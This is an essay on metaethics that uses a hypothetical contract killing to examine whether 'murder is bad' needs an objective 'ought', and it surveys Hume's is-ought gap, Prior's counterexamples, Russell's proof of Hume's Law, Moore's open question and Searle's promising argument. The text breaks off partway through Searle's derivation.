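# Can "murder is bad" be justified without an objective standard of "ought"?

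## What would it take to ground "murder is bad"?

Nearly everyone agrees that murder is bad and that nobody ought to commit it. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what such claims mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. Murder is a good test case because so few people dispute that it is bad, which lets philosophers focus on what supports the claim. Some people think the support must come from God. Others look to a standard of "ought" that binds everyone, whatever they want. Philosophers have long disagreed about what would remain of the claim if neither existed.

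### A paid killing

A man accepts money to shoot a stranger. She has never attacked or threatened anybody, he has nothing against her, and he does not care what happens to her. He waits outside her flat, shoots her twice, collects the rest of his fee and feels no remorse.

An observer could list many facts about this case. The bullets tore the victim's lungs. She was frightened and in pain for some minutes, and she wanted to live. Her brother grieves. The killer fired on purpose, for money, knowing what the shots would do. The country's law forbids what he did, and most people who hear about it are appalled. A doctor, detective, psychologist or pollster could establish each of these facts, but none of them is the fact that the killing was bad. The law and the public reaction come closest. But laws sometimes forbid harmless things and people are sometimes appalled by innocent ones, so neither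 establishes by itself that the killing was bad.

Wittgenstein (1965), in *Lecture on Ethics*, imagined an omniscient author who writes a book recording the movements of every body in the world and every state of every mind. The book would describe a murder in full physical and psychological detail, along with the pain or rage other people felt when they heard of it. Wittgenstein thought it would still contain "facts, facts, and facts but no Ethics", with the murder on the same level as the falling of a stone. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had similarly examined a "wilful murder" in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* and found the vice only in the observer's feeling of disapproval.

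Kovesi argues in *Moral Notions* that Hume's failure to find badness among the facts of a murder proves less than it seems to. If Hume may count only what the senses deliver, he should not be able to find the murder either. He would find only a man pushing sharp steel into the space that another man occupies, and the other man collapsing. Nobody perceives the murder as something extra, just as nobody perceives a table in addition to its legs and flat top, yet people know that some acts are murders and some objects are tables. Badness might likewise be what certain facts about the act add up to, rather than a further fact.

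Kovesi's reply works better against Hume than against Wittgenstein, because the book Wittgenstein imagines can include facts about tables and intentions. Wittgenstein also made the stronger claim that nothing in the book would logically imply an ethical judgment, though he offered this largely as something he found obvious. The list of facts by itself shows only that the ethical verdict is not among them.

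### The trouble with the word "murder"

"Murder" is a misleading example because its definition may already include wrongness. If the word means wrongful killing, then "murder is wrong" is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and about as informative. It needs no support from God or an objective standard. It would be true even if no killing had ever been wrong, because there would then have been no murders.

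On this definition, the real disagreement is about which killings are murders. Pacifists and defenders of just wars can agree that all murder is wrong but disagree about whether a soldier who shoots an enemy soldier has committed one. Arguments about execution, abortion and euthanasia can take the same form. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe faced this problem in 1956, when she opposed Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, arguing that he had authorised mass murder at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Stuchlik (2024) points out in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* that if "murder" means impermissible killing, a defender of the bombings can condemn all murder and still deny that the dead civilians were murdered.

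Anscombe rejected the definition of murder as wrongful killing. She thought a person should be able to reason "this would be murder, so I will not do it", which is useless if he must decide that the killing is wrong before he can call it murder. On her account, which Stuchlik reconstructs partly from unpublished papers, murder is killing for which the killer bears a special kind and degree of responsibility. But she recognized strong reasons to think the concept includes a moral judgment. A man who kills his wife by giving her a glass of petrol that he reasonably believes is gin has not murdered her, so blame seems to be part of the concept. When an attack on a military target kills civilians, people may have to decide whether the deaths were disproportionate before they can say whether they were murders. Her account also depends on whether the killer has an answer that clears him of guilt,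 which is hardly a purely descriptive question.

Philosophers call words like "murder" "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts "murder" with "killing" on this point. It also describes an open dispute over whether the condemnation is part of what makes "he committed murder" true or is only conveyed by the speaker's choice of word.

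The claim to be justified should be stated without the word "murder". Kovesi observed that someone who already understands the word learns nothing from being told that murder is wrong. Killings, however, are "a mixed bag from the moral point of view", and calling one of them wrong separates it from others. The claim that needs support is therefore one like "It was bad to shoot her, and he ought not to have done it", which is not true by definition, though hardly anyone doubts it.

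### Kinds of claim, and kinds of "ought"

A descriptive claim is about how things are, without evaluating them, such as "She died within four minutes." A normative claim is about what is good or bad, right or wrong, or what someone ought to do or has reason to do, such as "He ought not to have fired." A claim can contain a moral word and still be descriptive. For example, "Most people think the killing was bad" only describes what most people think.

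Some philosophers use "normative" only for claims about duty and right, but Eklund, in *Normative Concepts*, uses it broadly to cover both evaluative and deontic claims. Evaluative claims are about what is good or bad ("It is bad that she died"). Deontic claims are about what someone ought to do, has a duty to do, or would be wrong to do ("He had a duty not to shoot her"). The two kinds are closely related, but a claim of one kind does not automatically imply the corresponding claim of the other. If a loose roof tile had killed the same woman, her death would still have been bad, but perhaps nobody would have done anything wrong. One famous proposal for connecting them, which goes back to G. E. Moore, is that a person must do an action if and only if it is the best one available. Tappolet, in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, remarks that this may be true but is certainly not a truism.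 So an argument that establishes "murder is bad" needs a further step to establish "nobody ought to murder".

"Ought" is also ambiguous. A hypothetical "ought" depends on a person's aims. In an example Tappolet borrows from Ralph Wedgwood, a man ought to use a Phillips screwdriver to open a certain safe, but if he loses interest in the safe, the "ought" no longer applies. A categorical "ought", as in "He ought not to shoot her", is meant to apply to the killer whether or not sparing her would get him anything he wants.

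Wittgenstein illustrated the difference by comparing tennis with lying. If someone tells me that I play tennis badly and I answer that I do not want to play any better, they will accept my answer. If they criticize me for telling a preposterous lie and I answer that I do not want to behave any better, they will reply that I ought to want to. The paid killer is in the liar's position, because nobody stops condemning him on learning that he does not want to improve.

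### Two things "objective" can mean

People who ask for an objective standard of "ought" are usually asking for two things at once.

One is stance-independence. Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence* defines a stance as an attitude or an activity of taking one up, whether actual or merely possible. A fact is stance-independent, roughly, if a complete account of what it consists in mentions no stance. A stance-independent truth is therefore true whatever anyone believes, wants, feels or has agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares two facts about a diamond. The diamond would still be made of carbon if everyone thought otherwise, but it would no longer be worth $1,000 if we all came to think it worth less. The corresponding question about the paid killing is whether it would stop being bad if everybody came to approve of it.

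If the badness of the killing is stance-independent, it doesn't depend on what people think of the killing or of the standard by which they judge it. It can still depend on the states of mind of the people involved, since the woman's terror and the killer's intention surely matter to how bad the killing was. Stance-dependent facts can also be easy to know, as when a jeweller knows what a diamond is worth. If the badness of the killing turned out to be more like the diamond's price than its carbon composition, people could still know that the killing was bad.

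People also want an "ought" with authority, one that gives a person real reason to comply. Rules of etiquette lack this authority. The rule about which fork to use applies even to a guest who despises etiquette, but he can ignore it without overlooking any real reason to follow it. Eklund calls this merely formal normativity. He admits that it is difficult to say exactly what authority adds, though philosophers generally agree that it adds something. A person is asking about this difference when they grant that morality requires something and then ask, "ought I really to do it?"

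A reason can have authority over the killer without forcing him to act, so he might have overwhelming reason to put the gun away and still shoot. Wittgenstein required more when he described the absolute good as something that everyone, whatever his tastes, "would necessarily bring about or feel guilty for not bringing about". He concluded that no state of affairs has "the coercive power of an absolute judge". He may well be right about that, but what people inevitably do or feel is a separate question from whether the killer has a reason that he is ignoring.

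A view can make wrongness stance-independent without giving it authority. Suppose wrongness is simply the property of causing needless suffering. The shooting caused needless suffering whatever anyone thinks about it, but the killer can admit this and still ask why it should matter to him. Copp (1991), in *Moral realism*, raised a similar objection to David Brink, who defended moral facts as part of the natural world. Copp argued that Brink's theory could not explain the normativity of moral judgment.

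A reason can also depend on what someone wants and seem no less real for it. If the killer wants his own daughter to recover from an illness, he has a reason to buy her medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is easier to explain how moral demands arise if they come from our desires, judgments or institutions than if they exist independently of us.

Knowing that someone is a moral realist does not tell us whether he thinks the killer has a reason to stop, because the term "moral realism" covers several claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026), the common core of realism is that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, and only some accounts add that the facts are independent of human thought. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) divides the position into semantic, ontological,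 metaphysical and normative "faces".

### Four things "grounding" can mean

Someone who asks what grounds "the killing was bad" may want it deduced from premises. The obvious way to deduce it from the list of facts is to add a premise such as "it is bad to kill, for money, a person who threatens nobody". This is a bridge principle, meaning a premise that links a descriptive claim to a normative one, and a sceptic will ask what supports it.

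Someone else may want a definition of "bad" in words that are not themselves evaluative, so that anyone who understood it could infer the conclusion from the list. A third person wants to know what makes the claim true, meaning which facts about the shooting its badness consists in or results from. The killer may want a reason to act on the claim.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. The premises "whatever the law forbids is bad" and "the law forbids shooting strangers" entail that shooting strangers is bad, but few people think the law makes it bad. The prospect of prison gives the killer a reason not to fire, but it doesn't make firing bad either. It is also possible to fail at one task and succeed at another. Eklund points out that "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but can still stand for the same thing. Similarly, philosophers might fail to find a descriptive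 phrase that means the same as "bad" and still be able to say what the badness of the shooting consists in.

### Three tests and the main answers

We can test an answer by asking whether it makes "murder is bad" (1) true, in the sense that killings like the paid one are bad, (2) true whatever anyone thinks, and (3) binding on a killer who does not care. An objective standard of "ought", one that is both stance-independent and authoritative, would pass all three tests. Anyone who hopes to justify the claim without such a standard has to give up the second test, the third, or both, and then explain why what is left counts as a justification. Some philosophers give up the first test as well.

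The main positions are these:

- Theists who rest morality on God hold that the killing is wrong because God forbids it, or because it is contrary to God's nature.
- Non-naturalists hold that there are stance-independent moral facts and that these are not facts of the natural world.
- Naturalists hold that moral facts exist and are part of the natural world, perhaps as facts about suffering or about what human beings need.
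- Desire-based theorists derive what a person ought to do from what people want, or from what they would agree to in view of what they want.
- Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what follows from the standpoint of agents who value or reason, and the followers of Immanuel Kant among them think that reason alone can bind the killer.
- Expressivists hold that moral sentences get their meaning from the attitudes they express and not from facts they describe.
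- Error theorists hold that moral claims aim to state facts and that none of them succeeds.

The labels can overlap. A philosopher who identifies goodness with whatever a person approves of is a naturalist, because approval is an ordinary psychological fact, but also denies that goodness is stance-independent.

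## Can logic alone take us from "is" to "ought"?

In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume followed his examination of the "wilful murder" with a single paragraph about "is" and "ought". He wrote that in every system of morality he had read, the author reasons for a while about God or human affairs in sentences joined by "is" and "is not", then slips without comment into sentences joined by "ought" and "ought not". Hume held that an "ought" expresses a new relation, and he asked for an explanation of how anyone could deduce it from claims of an entirely different kind, which he said "seems altogether inconceivable". He thought that paying attention to the change would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality". In the paid killing, the change comes between "he shot her for money, and she wanted to live" and "he ought not to have shot her".

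### A ban or a challenge

Until the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers read Hume's paragraph as a ban on inferring an "ought" from an "is", and they still call the ban "Hume's Law". In 1959 Alasdair MacIntyre proposed that Hume was only challenging other writers to explain the step, and that Hume went on to take it himself. Hume did write only that the step "seems" inconceivable. He also appears to take it in a later book, where he argues that celibacy, fasting, penance and the other "monkish virtues" are vices because they harm and displease both the people who have them and everyone else.

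In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu defends the ban. Hume used the same polite wording about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, when he asked his opponents to produce their reasoning but was sure that they had none. Besides, asking an author to fill in a missing step would hardly subvert his system. Qu thinks that Hume's argument about the monkish virtues relied on a further premise, that traits which harm and displease everyone are vices. This premise is a bridge principle, so the argument does not run from "is" alone.

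MacIntyre had anticipated this answer and dismissed the extra premise as a compressed definition. But Hume said he had discovered it by observing which traits people praise and blame, and one does not discover a definition that way. According to Qu, getting from what people praise to what really is a virtue also requires a moral premise, perhaps that people are generally right about morality. Qu adds that some moral premises may have no further support.

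Qu also argues that Hume's ban on deriving "ought" from "is" was wider than most of its defenders suppose. In the eighteenth century, "deduction" could mean any kind of argument, and Hume concluded that reason does not perceive vice and virtue at all. He could not have reached that conclusion by ruling out only strict proofs, since he counted probable reasoning as reasoning.

Logicians have mostly studied a narrower claim, which they can state exactly. An argument is valid, and its premises entail its conclusion, if the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. The simplest version of Hume's Law, that no valid argument has only descriptive premises and a normative conclusion, is false.

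### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician A. N. Prior refuted it in 1960 with examples like this one:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The argument is silly but valid, because an "either/or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is. Now consider a second argument, which uses the same "either/or" sentence as a premise:

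- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This is valid too, since ruling out one alternative leaves the other. Prior asked whether the "either/or" sentence is normative. If it is, the argument about tea being common has a descriptive premise and a normative conclusion. If it is not, the argument about tea being uncommon has two descriptive premises and a plainly normative conclusion. Either way, the simple ban fails. As Pigden (2025) remarks in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, Prior needed only pure logic to show this.

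Humberstone explains in *A Farewell to Fragility* why it does not help to put the "either/or" sentence in a third class of "mixed" sentences. The ban was meant to stop anyone from reaching a moral conclusion from premises that all lie outside morality, and mixed sentences would still lie outside it.

Rejecting the rule that ruling out one alternative leaves the other, as some logicians do, doesn't help much either. Humberstone gives a version of the dilemma that doesn't need this rule, though it assumes that the negation of a non-moral sentence is always non-moral. Suppose the "either/or" sentence is non-moral. Then its negation is also non-moral. The negation entails that it is not the case that every New Zealander ought to be shot, so by the ban this conclusion is non-moral too. The negation of this conclusion is then also non-moral, but it entails that every New Zealander ought to be shot.

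A more natural complaint is that the "ought" in the tea-drinking conclusion is idle, since nobody who accepts that tea-drinking is common in England learns anything about how to treat New Zealanders. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, recounts Prior's reply that the same "either/or" sentence can also follow from premises that give it force. Suppose that anyone who does what is not common in England ought to be shot, and that all New Zealanders drink tea. It follows that if the English seldom drink tea, every New Zealander ought to be shot, which is just what the "either/or" sentence amounts to. So the sentence is not idle in itself.

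Another way to weaken the ban would be to limit it to simple conclusions of the form "so-and-so ought to do such-and-such". Singer objects that this leaves out too much. "Either Jane ought to eat tomato soup or Ange ought to buy garlic bread" is not simple in this sense, yet a ban worth having should also rule out deducing it from plain facts. Even the limited ban has a counterexample. Suppose that "to flurg" means to do something one ought not to do in front of children. From "Lauren is in front of children" it follows that Lauren ought not to flurg. Likewise, if "murder" means killing that one ought not to commit, "he ought not to murder her" follows from any premise at all.

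*Two Versions of Hume's Law* (Brown, 2015) argues that people mistakenly check whether each premise is non-moral on its own, when they should check the premises together. "You are either a genius or an idiot" is not offensive, and neither is "You are no genius", but anyone who asserts both has insulted you. Likewise, the two premises about tea being uncommon might each be non-moral and still make a moral claim when combined. Brown's version of the ban is therefore that if premises entail a moral sentence, their conjunction is itself moral.

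This version avoids Prior's objection, but it has an awkward consequence. In standard logic, "There are no Australians" entails "All Australians are morally depraved", because a claim about all Australians is automatically true if there are none. So Brown has to say that "All Australians are morally depraved" is not a moral sentence, and that it only seems to be one because people who say it normally imply that some Australians exist and are depraved.

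### "Ought" implies "can"

George Mavrodes published a different counterexample in 1964, and it is harder to dismiss as a trick. Many moral philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that if someone ought to do something, he can do it. It follows that if someone cannot do something, it is not the case that he ought to do it. Suppose that the murdered woman's neighbour was asleep on the floor below and could not have stopped the bullet. Then it is not the case that he ought to have stopped it, so a premise about only what he was able to do has led to a conclusion about his duties.

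Gillian Russell shows in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) that the same reasoning leads to conclusions without a "not". If something cannot fail to happen, then it is not the case that it ought not to happen, which means it is permissible. A claim about what is permissible is surely normative, even if "it is not the case that he ought to" only denies a duty and so perhaps is not.

Someone could also deny that "ought implies can" belongs to logic. It would then be a bridge principle, and Mavrodes's argument would have an unstated normative premise. That defence is reasonable, but it requires deciding which principles governing "ought" are logical, and the attempts to repair Hume's Law differ on this.

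### Idle words and irrelevant contents

Charles Pigden offered a repair in 1989. He started from the old idea that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not already in the premises. Prior's tea-drinking example seems to refute this idea too, because its conclusion mentions New Zealanders and its premise does not. But Pigden observed that the argument stays valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with "are hedgehogs". He proved that whenever a non-logical expression occurs in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, any other expression of the same grammatical type can replace it without making the argument invalid. Pigden calls such an occurrence vacuous.

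The argument from tea being uncommon does not threaten this result, because "ought to be shot" already occurs in its premises. The argument's validity depends on that phrase, since the conclusion no longer follows if we change it to "is a hedgehog" in the premise alone. The "either/or" sentence is therefore moral as a premise of this argument, but not really moral as the conclusion of the other.

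Pigden's result isn't specific to morality. As he points out, nobody can deduce conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs either. But the result covers only non-logical words, and many logicians treat "ought" as a logical word, in a field called deontic logic. In most systems of deontic logic, "if he ought to do it, then it is permissible for him to do it" is a logical truth, so it follows from any premise. The word "ought" matters here, because the sentence would not stay a logical truth if just any word replaced it. Pigden has to reply that deontic logic is not really logic. He also has to deny that Mavrodes's argument is valid by logic alone, because "the neighbour could not stop the bullet, so it is not the case that he ought to" becomes invalid if "wants" replaces "ought".

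Gerhard Schurz took the opposite approach in a 1997 book, counting "ought" as a logical expression. He argued that if a valid argument has an "ought" in its conclusion but none in its premises, then what follows the "ought" is irrelevant, and anything else could replace it without making the argument invalid. The tea-drinking argument remains valid if "shot" is replaced with, in Pigden's words, "praised pampered and preserved".

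According to Pigden, Schurz's proof covers logics that have no bridge principles built in. This matters for Mavrodes's argument. The neighbour's inability to stop the bullet does not imply that he has no duty to pay his rent, so the content of the "ought" is relevant in that argument. Schurz also had to start with an agreed list of normative words. Russell considers this a weakness because people who propose counterexamples to Hume's Law often dispute which words belong on the list.

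### Russell's theorem

Russell's own proof uses a test instead of the list of words. She adopts a standard way of giving meaning to "ought" in logic. A model consists of some possible worlds, one of which is the actual world, and a record of which plain facts hold in each. It also labels at least one world as ideal (Russell's term is "superb"). "It ought to be that *p*" is true in the model if *p* is true in every ideal world, and "it is permissible that *p*" is true if *p* is true in at least one of them. "Ought implies can" is valid in this system because every ideal world is a possible world.

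By Russell's definition, a sentence is normative if it is true in some model and could be made false by changing only which worlds in that model count as ideal, while all the worlds and plain facts stay the same. Otherwise it is descriptive. A set of premises is descriptive if, whenever all the premises are true, no such change could make any of them false.

The theorem is that descriptive premises cannot entail a normative conclusion unless they guarantee that the conclusion would stay true however one redrew the class of ideal worlds. To prove this, suppose the premises do not guarantee it. Then there is a model in which the premises are true and some change to the class of ideal worlds makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they stay true after that change. The changed model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

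An earlier version of the theorem, in Restall and Russell's *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), needed no "unless" clause because it called a sentence normative only if it could be made false starting from *every* model in which it is true. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, pointed out that under this definition "Every citizen ought to vote" is neither normative nor descriptive, so the theorem did not cover it. He also showed that the theorem failed in a language with a word for "necessary", because "this is necessary" is descriptive and entails "this is obligatory". Russell now requires only that a normative sentence can be made false starting from *some* model in which it is true, so the theorem covers the sentence about voting. The "unless" clause deals with necessity.

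### A model with two worlds

A model with two possible worlds shows how the test works. In Shot, the actual world, the paid killer fires. In Spared, he puts the gun away. In both worlds, the neighbour does not stop a bullet and tea-drinking is common in England. Suppose first that Spared is the only ideal world, and then that Shot is.

| Sentence | Only Spared is ideal | Only Shot is ideal |
|---|---|---|
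| He fires. | true | true |
| He could have held his fire. | true | true |
| He ought not to fire. | true | false |
| It is permissible for him to fire. | false | true |
| The neighbour cannot stop the bullet. | true | true |
| It is not the case that the neighbour ought to stop the bullet. | true | true |
| Tea-drinking is common in England, or the killer ought not to fire. | true | true |

Changing which world is ideal reverses the verdicts on the shooting but does not affect the reports of fact. (If both worlds were ideal, he would be permitted either to fire or not to.) A sentence such as "either he ought to fire or it is not the case that he ought to" stays true throughout, because it is logically true and so holds in every model. Russell therefore counts it as descriptive, although it contains an "ought".

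We can now run Prior's dilemma, with "the killer ought not to fire" in place of the sentence about New Zealanders. The first argument goes from "tea-drinking is common" to "tea-drinking is common, or the killer ought not to fire". The premise is descriptive. The conclusion is true on both settings here, but only because tea-drinking is common. It still counts as normative, because in other models a change of ideal would make it false. The "unless" clause allows the argument to be valid, because wherever tea-drinking is common, the conclusion stays true however the ideal changes.

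For the other half of the dilemma, now suppose that tea-drinking is not common in either world. The premises are "tea-drinking is not common" and "tea-drinking is common, or the killer ought not to fire". If only Spared is ideal, both premises are true. If only Shot is ideal, the second is false, because both of its parts are false. The premises taken together are therefore normative, so the argument derives its "ought" from another "ought".

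Mavrodes's argument falls under the "unless" clause. There is no possible world in which the neighbour stops the bullet. He therefore doesn't stop it in the ideal worlds, whichever those are, so it cannot be true that he ought to stop it.

The clause does not help anyone deduce that the killer ought not to have fired. Any consistent list of descriptive facts that includes the fact that he fired is true in some model. If we make the actual world the only ideal one in that model, everything on the list is still true, but "he ought not to fire" is false, because he fires in the only ideal world. The list therefore does not entail that he ought not to fire, and adding more descriptive facts would not change this. For entries that are descriptive by Russell's test, this proves what Wittgenstein only asserted about his omniscient author's book.

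Strictly, this covers "ought" and "permissible" but not "bad", which the model doesn't include. A similar construction could change which states of affairs count as bad without changing the other facts.

Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, proposed a derivation that looks more promising than Prior's, because its premises could well be true and its conclusion matters:

- Some ethical sentences are true.
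- Either no ethical sentence is true, or torturing babies for fun is wrong.
- Therefore, torturing babies for fun is wrong.

Maitzen argued that the "either/or" premise is not ethical, at least in some circumstances. If no ethical sentence were true, this premise would still be true, so it could not be an ethical sentence. He was answering Toomas Karmo, who in 1988 defined ethical sentences as those whose truth varies with the ethical standard. But Maitzen's derivation seems to have the same flaw as the argument from tea being uncommon. On a standard that condemns theft and permits torturing babies, some ethical sentences are true, but the "either/or" premise is false. The two premises can be true together only on some moral standards, so accepting both already means taking a side on a moral question.

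### Does the definition of "descriptive" take sides?

Russell's test relies on letting the ideal worlds vary freely while the facts stay fixed. Woods and Maguire argued in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* (2017) that definitions of this type are not neutral in metaethics. They criticized the 2010 version of the theorem and a similar one by Singer, who pairs each possible world with a set of norms.

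Some philosophers think that certain moral claims are conceptual truths, for example that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. If they are right, every coherent moral standard includes this claim, so changing the standard can't make it false, and it counts as descriptive under the test. Suppose that all Bob has ever done is inconvenience you. It follows that torturing Bob would be wrong. This conclusion is clearly moral, but it must also count as descriptive, because it follows from premises that do.

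The test can also err in the other direction, by counting descriptive claims as ethical. Suppose that moral norms are simply the conventions that people in a society follow. Then there is no possible world where people shun and condemn stealing but the norms allow it. The truth of the report "people tend to avoid stealing" would vary with the norms, so the test would count it as an ethical claim. If John Searle was right that promising creates an obligation by the meaning of the word, the test would also count reports of what people say when they promise as ethical. Searle's attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is" would then start from a premise that the test already counts as an "ought".

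Russell's later theorem removes one of Woods and Maguire's complaints. They had objected that if whatever must be so ought to be so, then the 2010 definition turns obligations into descriptive claims. In the 2022 version, "he ought not to fire" is normative if changing the ideal would make it false in at least one model, and the model with two worlds is one.

The complaint about conceptual truths still stands if we discard every model that violates them, but a defender of Hume's Law can refuse to discard any. Logic fixes only the meanings of logical words, which is why "he is a bachelor, so he is unmarried" is not valid by its logical form alone. Similarly, a claim about torture might be true because of what "wrong" means without being a truth of logic. Woods and Maguire accept that there is a purely logical gap of this kind but consider it "rather uninteresting". They point out that we could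 pair each world with a favoured octopus instead of a set of norms, and then prove that no octopus-free premises yield a substantive conclusion about the octopus.

This reply raises a problem for Russell, because her models build in one principle about "ought", that it implies "can". A critic may fairly ask why that principle is allowed in and the wrongness of torture is kept out. Pigden avoids the question by building in no such principles, and Woods and Maguire exempt his result and Schurz's from their criticism for much the same reason. Whether we follow Pigden or Russell, the facts about the paid killing do not logically entail that it was wrong, even if "ought implies can" is a truth of logic. Logical autonomy, the thesis that logic alone never yields a substantive normative conclusion from descriptive premises, survives the objection. None of these proofs settles the separate question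 of whether logic could yield such a conclusion with the help of truths about meaning.

### Other gaps of the same kind

Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) gives a strong reason to doubt that the gap between "is" and "ought" shows, as some people think, that moral claims are not really true or false. She compares Hume's Law with several other barriers that philosophers treat almost as platitudes. For example, nobody can deduce a universal claim from claims about particular cases, or a claim about the future from claims about the past.

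These barriers face counterexamples like Prior's, and she defends the barriers by the same method. Pigden illustrates this with the Cambridge spies. In a model that contains only Burgess and Maclean, who fled to Russia, "all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true. Adding Blunt and Cairncross, who did not flee there, makes the universal claim false, while "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" stays true. The universal claim is vulnerable to adding individuals, just as "he ought not to fire" is vulnerable to a change in the ideal worlds. Claims about the future are vulnerable to swapping one possible future for another.

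Pigden concludes that the theorem lends no support to non-cognitivism, the view that moral claims do not state facts. Nobody thinks that "all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is neither true nor false because it does not follow from reports about individual spies. So philosophers who believe in moral facts need not attack Hume's Law. The theorem is also compatible with the common view that the moral facts could not differ unless some ordinary fact differed too, because a necessary connection need not be a logical one.

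Russell illustrates a barrier concerning words like "I" and "here" with David Lewis's example of two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and hurls thunderbolts. Each knows every truth that can be stated without words like "I" and "here", but neither can work out which of the two gods he is. There is a truth about which god he is, even though it does not follow from the truths he knows. Similarly, a verdict on the killing may still be true even though it does not follow from Wittgenstein's book.

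The comparison with universal and future claims also shows that people can be justified in believing what they cannot deduce from their evidence. For example, almost everyone is justified in expecting next winter to be colder than the summer before it, though nobody can deduce that it will be. This would not have reassured Hume, who thought that reason could not support such expectations either. On Qu's reading, he also meant to exclude probable arguments for an "ought" along with deductive ones. But past winters are evidence about the next one, and anyone who doubts the forecast can wait and see. It is much less clear what would count as evidence that the killer ought not to have fired, or what a doubter could wait for.

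## Can the meaning of words supply the missing step?

"Fritz is a bachelor, so he has no wife" is a good inference because of what "bachelor" means, not because of its logical form. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, compares it with "Obama is a Democrat, so he has no trousers", which has the same form but a true premise and a false conclusion. Adding the premise "No bachelor has a wife" makes the argument about Fritz valid by its form. Philosophers call such a premise analytic, meaning that it is true because of what its words mean.

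The proofs of logical autonomy don't rule out a similar repair for "ought". Perhaps some truth of meaning leads from "he shot a stranger for money" to "he did what he ought not to do". Such a bridge principle would need no moral support, since anyone who rejected it would only show that he had misunderstood the words. Semantic autonomy is the thesis that no such principle exists, so that even logic and truths of meaning together never yield a substantive normative conclusion from descriptive premises. This is stronger than logical autonomy and much harder to establish. "Murder is wrong" does not refute it, because if that sentence is true by definition, "he murdered her" is already a normative claim.

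### Moore's open question

Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, argued that nobody can define "good". People can ask whether pleasure is good without being confused about what "good" means. If "good" meant "pleasant", they would only be asking whether pleasure is pleasant. Moore held that the same objection applies to every possible definition, and he concluded that "good" stands for something simple, which nobody can analyse into parts.

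Moore tested the argument on the definition of "good" as "what we desire to desire", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Bertrand Russell. On this definition, "a quiet life is good" means that we desire to desire a quiet life. But it still makes sense to ask whether it is good that we desire to desire a quiet life. By the definition, that question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire a quiet life?", and nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind. Moore allowed that everything we desire to desire may in fact be good. But we understand a person who doubts it, and he took this to show that "good" and "what we desire to desire" are different ideas.

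The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out that the test also works on "ought", "right" and "duty". The question "The shooting caused needless suffering, but was it wrong?" has an obvious answer, but it is not confused in the way "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is.

In 1939 the American philosopher William Frankena accused Moore of begging the question. Someone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will say that the question about pleasure only seems open because people have not noticed what they mean by "good". If Moore insists that it is open, he seems to assume that this opponent is wrong. The charge is only partly fair, because Moore asked his readers to attend to what they have in mind when they ask the question, and they can do that before deciding whether the definition is right. But he tried only a few definitions and drew a conclusion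 about all possible ones.

A more damaging objection is that a correct definition need not be obvious. Suppose that "knowledge" simply means justified true belief. A competent speaker could still wonder whether every justified true belief is knowledge. If every correct definition had to be obvious to everyone who understood the word, no correct definition could ever teach anybody anything, a puzzle that philosophers call the paradox of analysis. So when a question seems open, that is some evidence that two expressions differ in meaning, but it isn't proof. (Another reply, based on water and H2O, grants that the meanings differ and denies that this settles what goodness is.)

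Someone could also accept Moore's conclusion that "bad" has no definition and still hold that, by the meaning of the word, it is bad to kill a harmless person for money. A sentence can be true by the meaning of a word without defining it, as "No bachelor has a wife" gives only part of what "bachelor" implies. Few people can take the question "He shot her for money, but was that bad?" seriously, but it is hard to tell whether this is due to the meaning of "bad" or to our confidence that such a killing is bad. Moore warned that people easily mistake a claim that is always true for one that nobody can deny without contradiction. A man who sincerely saw nothing bad in the shooting would strike most of us as having appalling values, rather than as misunderstanding the word.

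R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought that definitions of "good" fail because people use the word to commend things. If "good" only meant "sweet", "this apple is good because it is sweet" would mean that the apple is sweet because it is sweet, and the speaker would not be commending it. The American philosopher John Searle replied that this argument confuses what a word means with what people use it to do. His example was the apple label "Extra Fancy Grade", which the British agriculture ministry defined by a list of features. Any apple with those features is Extra Fancy Grade by definition, even though people use the label to grade apples and the list to describe them.

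Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, are sympathetic to Searle but doubt that the apple example establishes an "ought". The label may lose its ordinary evaluative meaning once the ministry stipulates a definition for it. It also isn't clear that the label means anyone ought to seek out such apples.

### Jones's five dollars

Searle's more famous attempt, *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), does end in an "ought". It starts from a report of what a man called Jones said and adds only premises that Searle considers factual or true by definition.

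| Statement | What takes us there |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." | This is the starting point, a plain fact. |
| 2. Jones promised to pay. | In the right conditions, saying those words is promising, and the conditions were right. |
| 3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay. | Promising is, by definition, placing oneself under an obligation. |
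| 4. Jones is under an obligation to pay. | People who place themselves under an obligation are under it, other things being equal, and here they are equal. |
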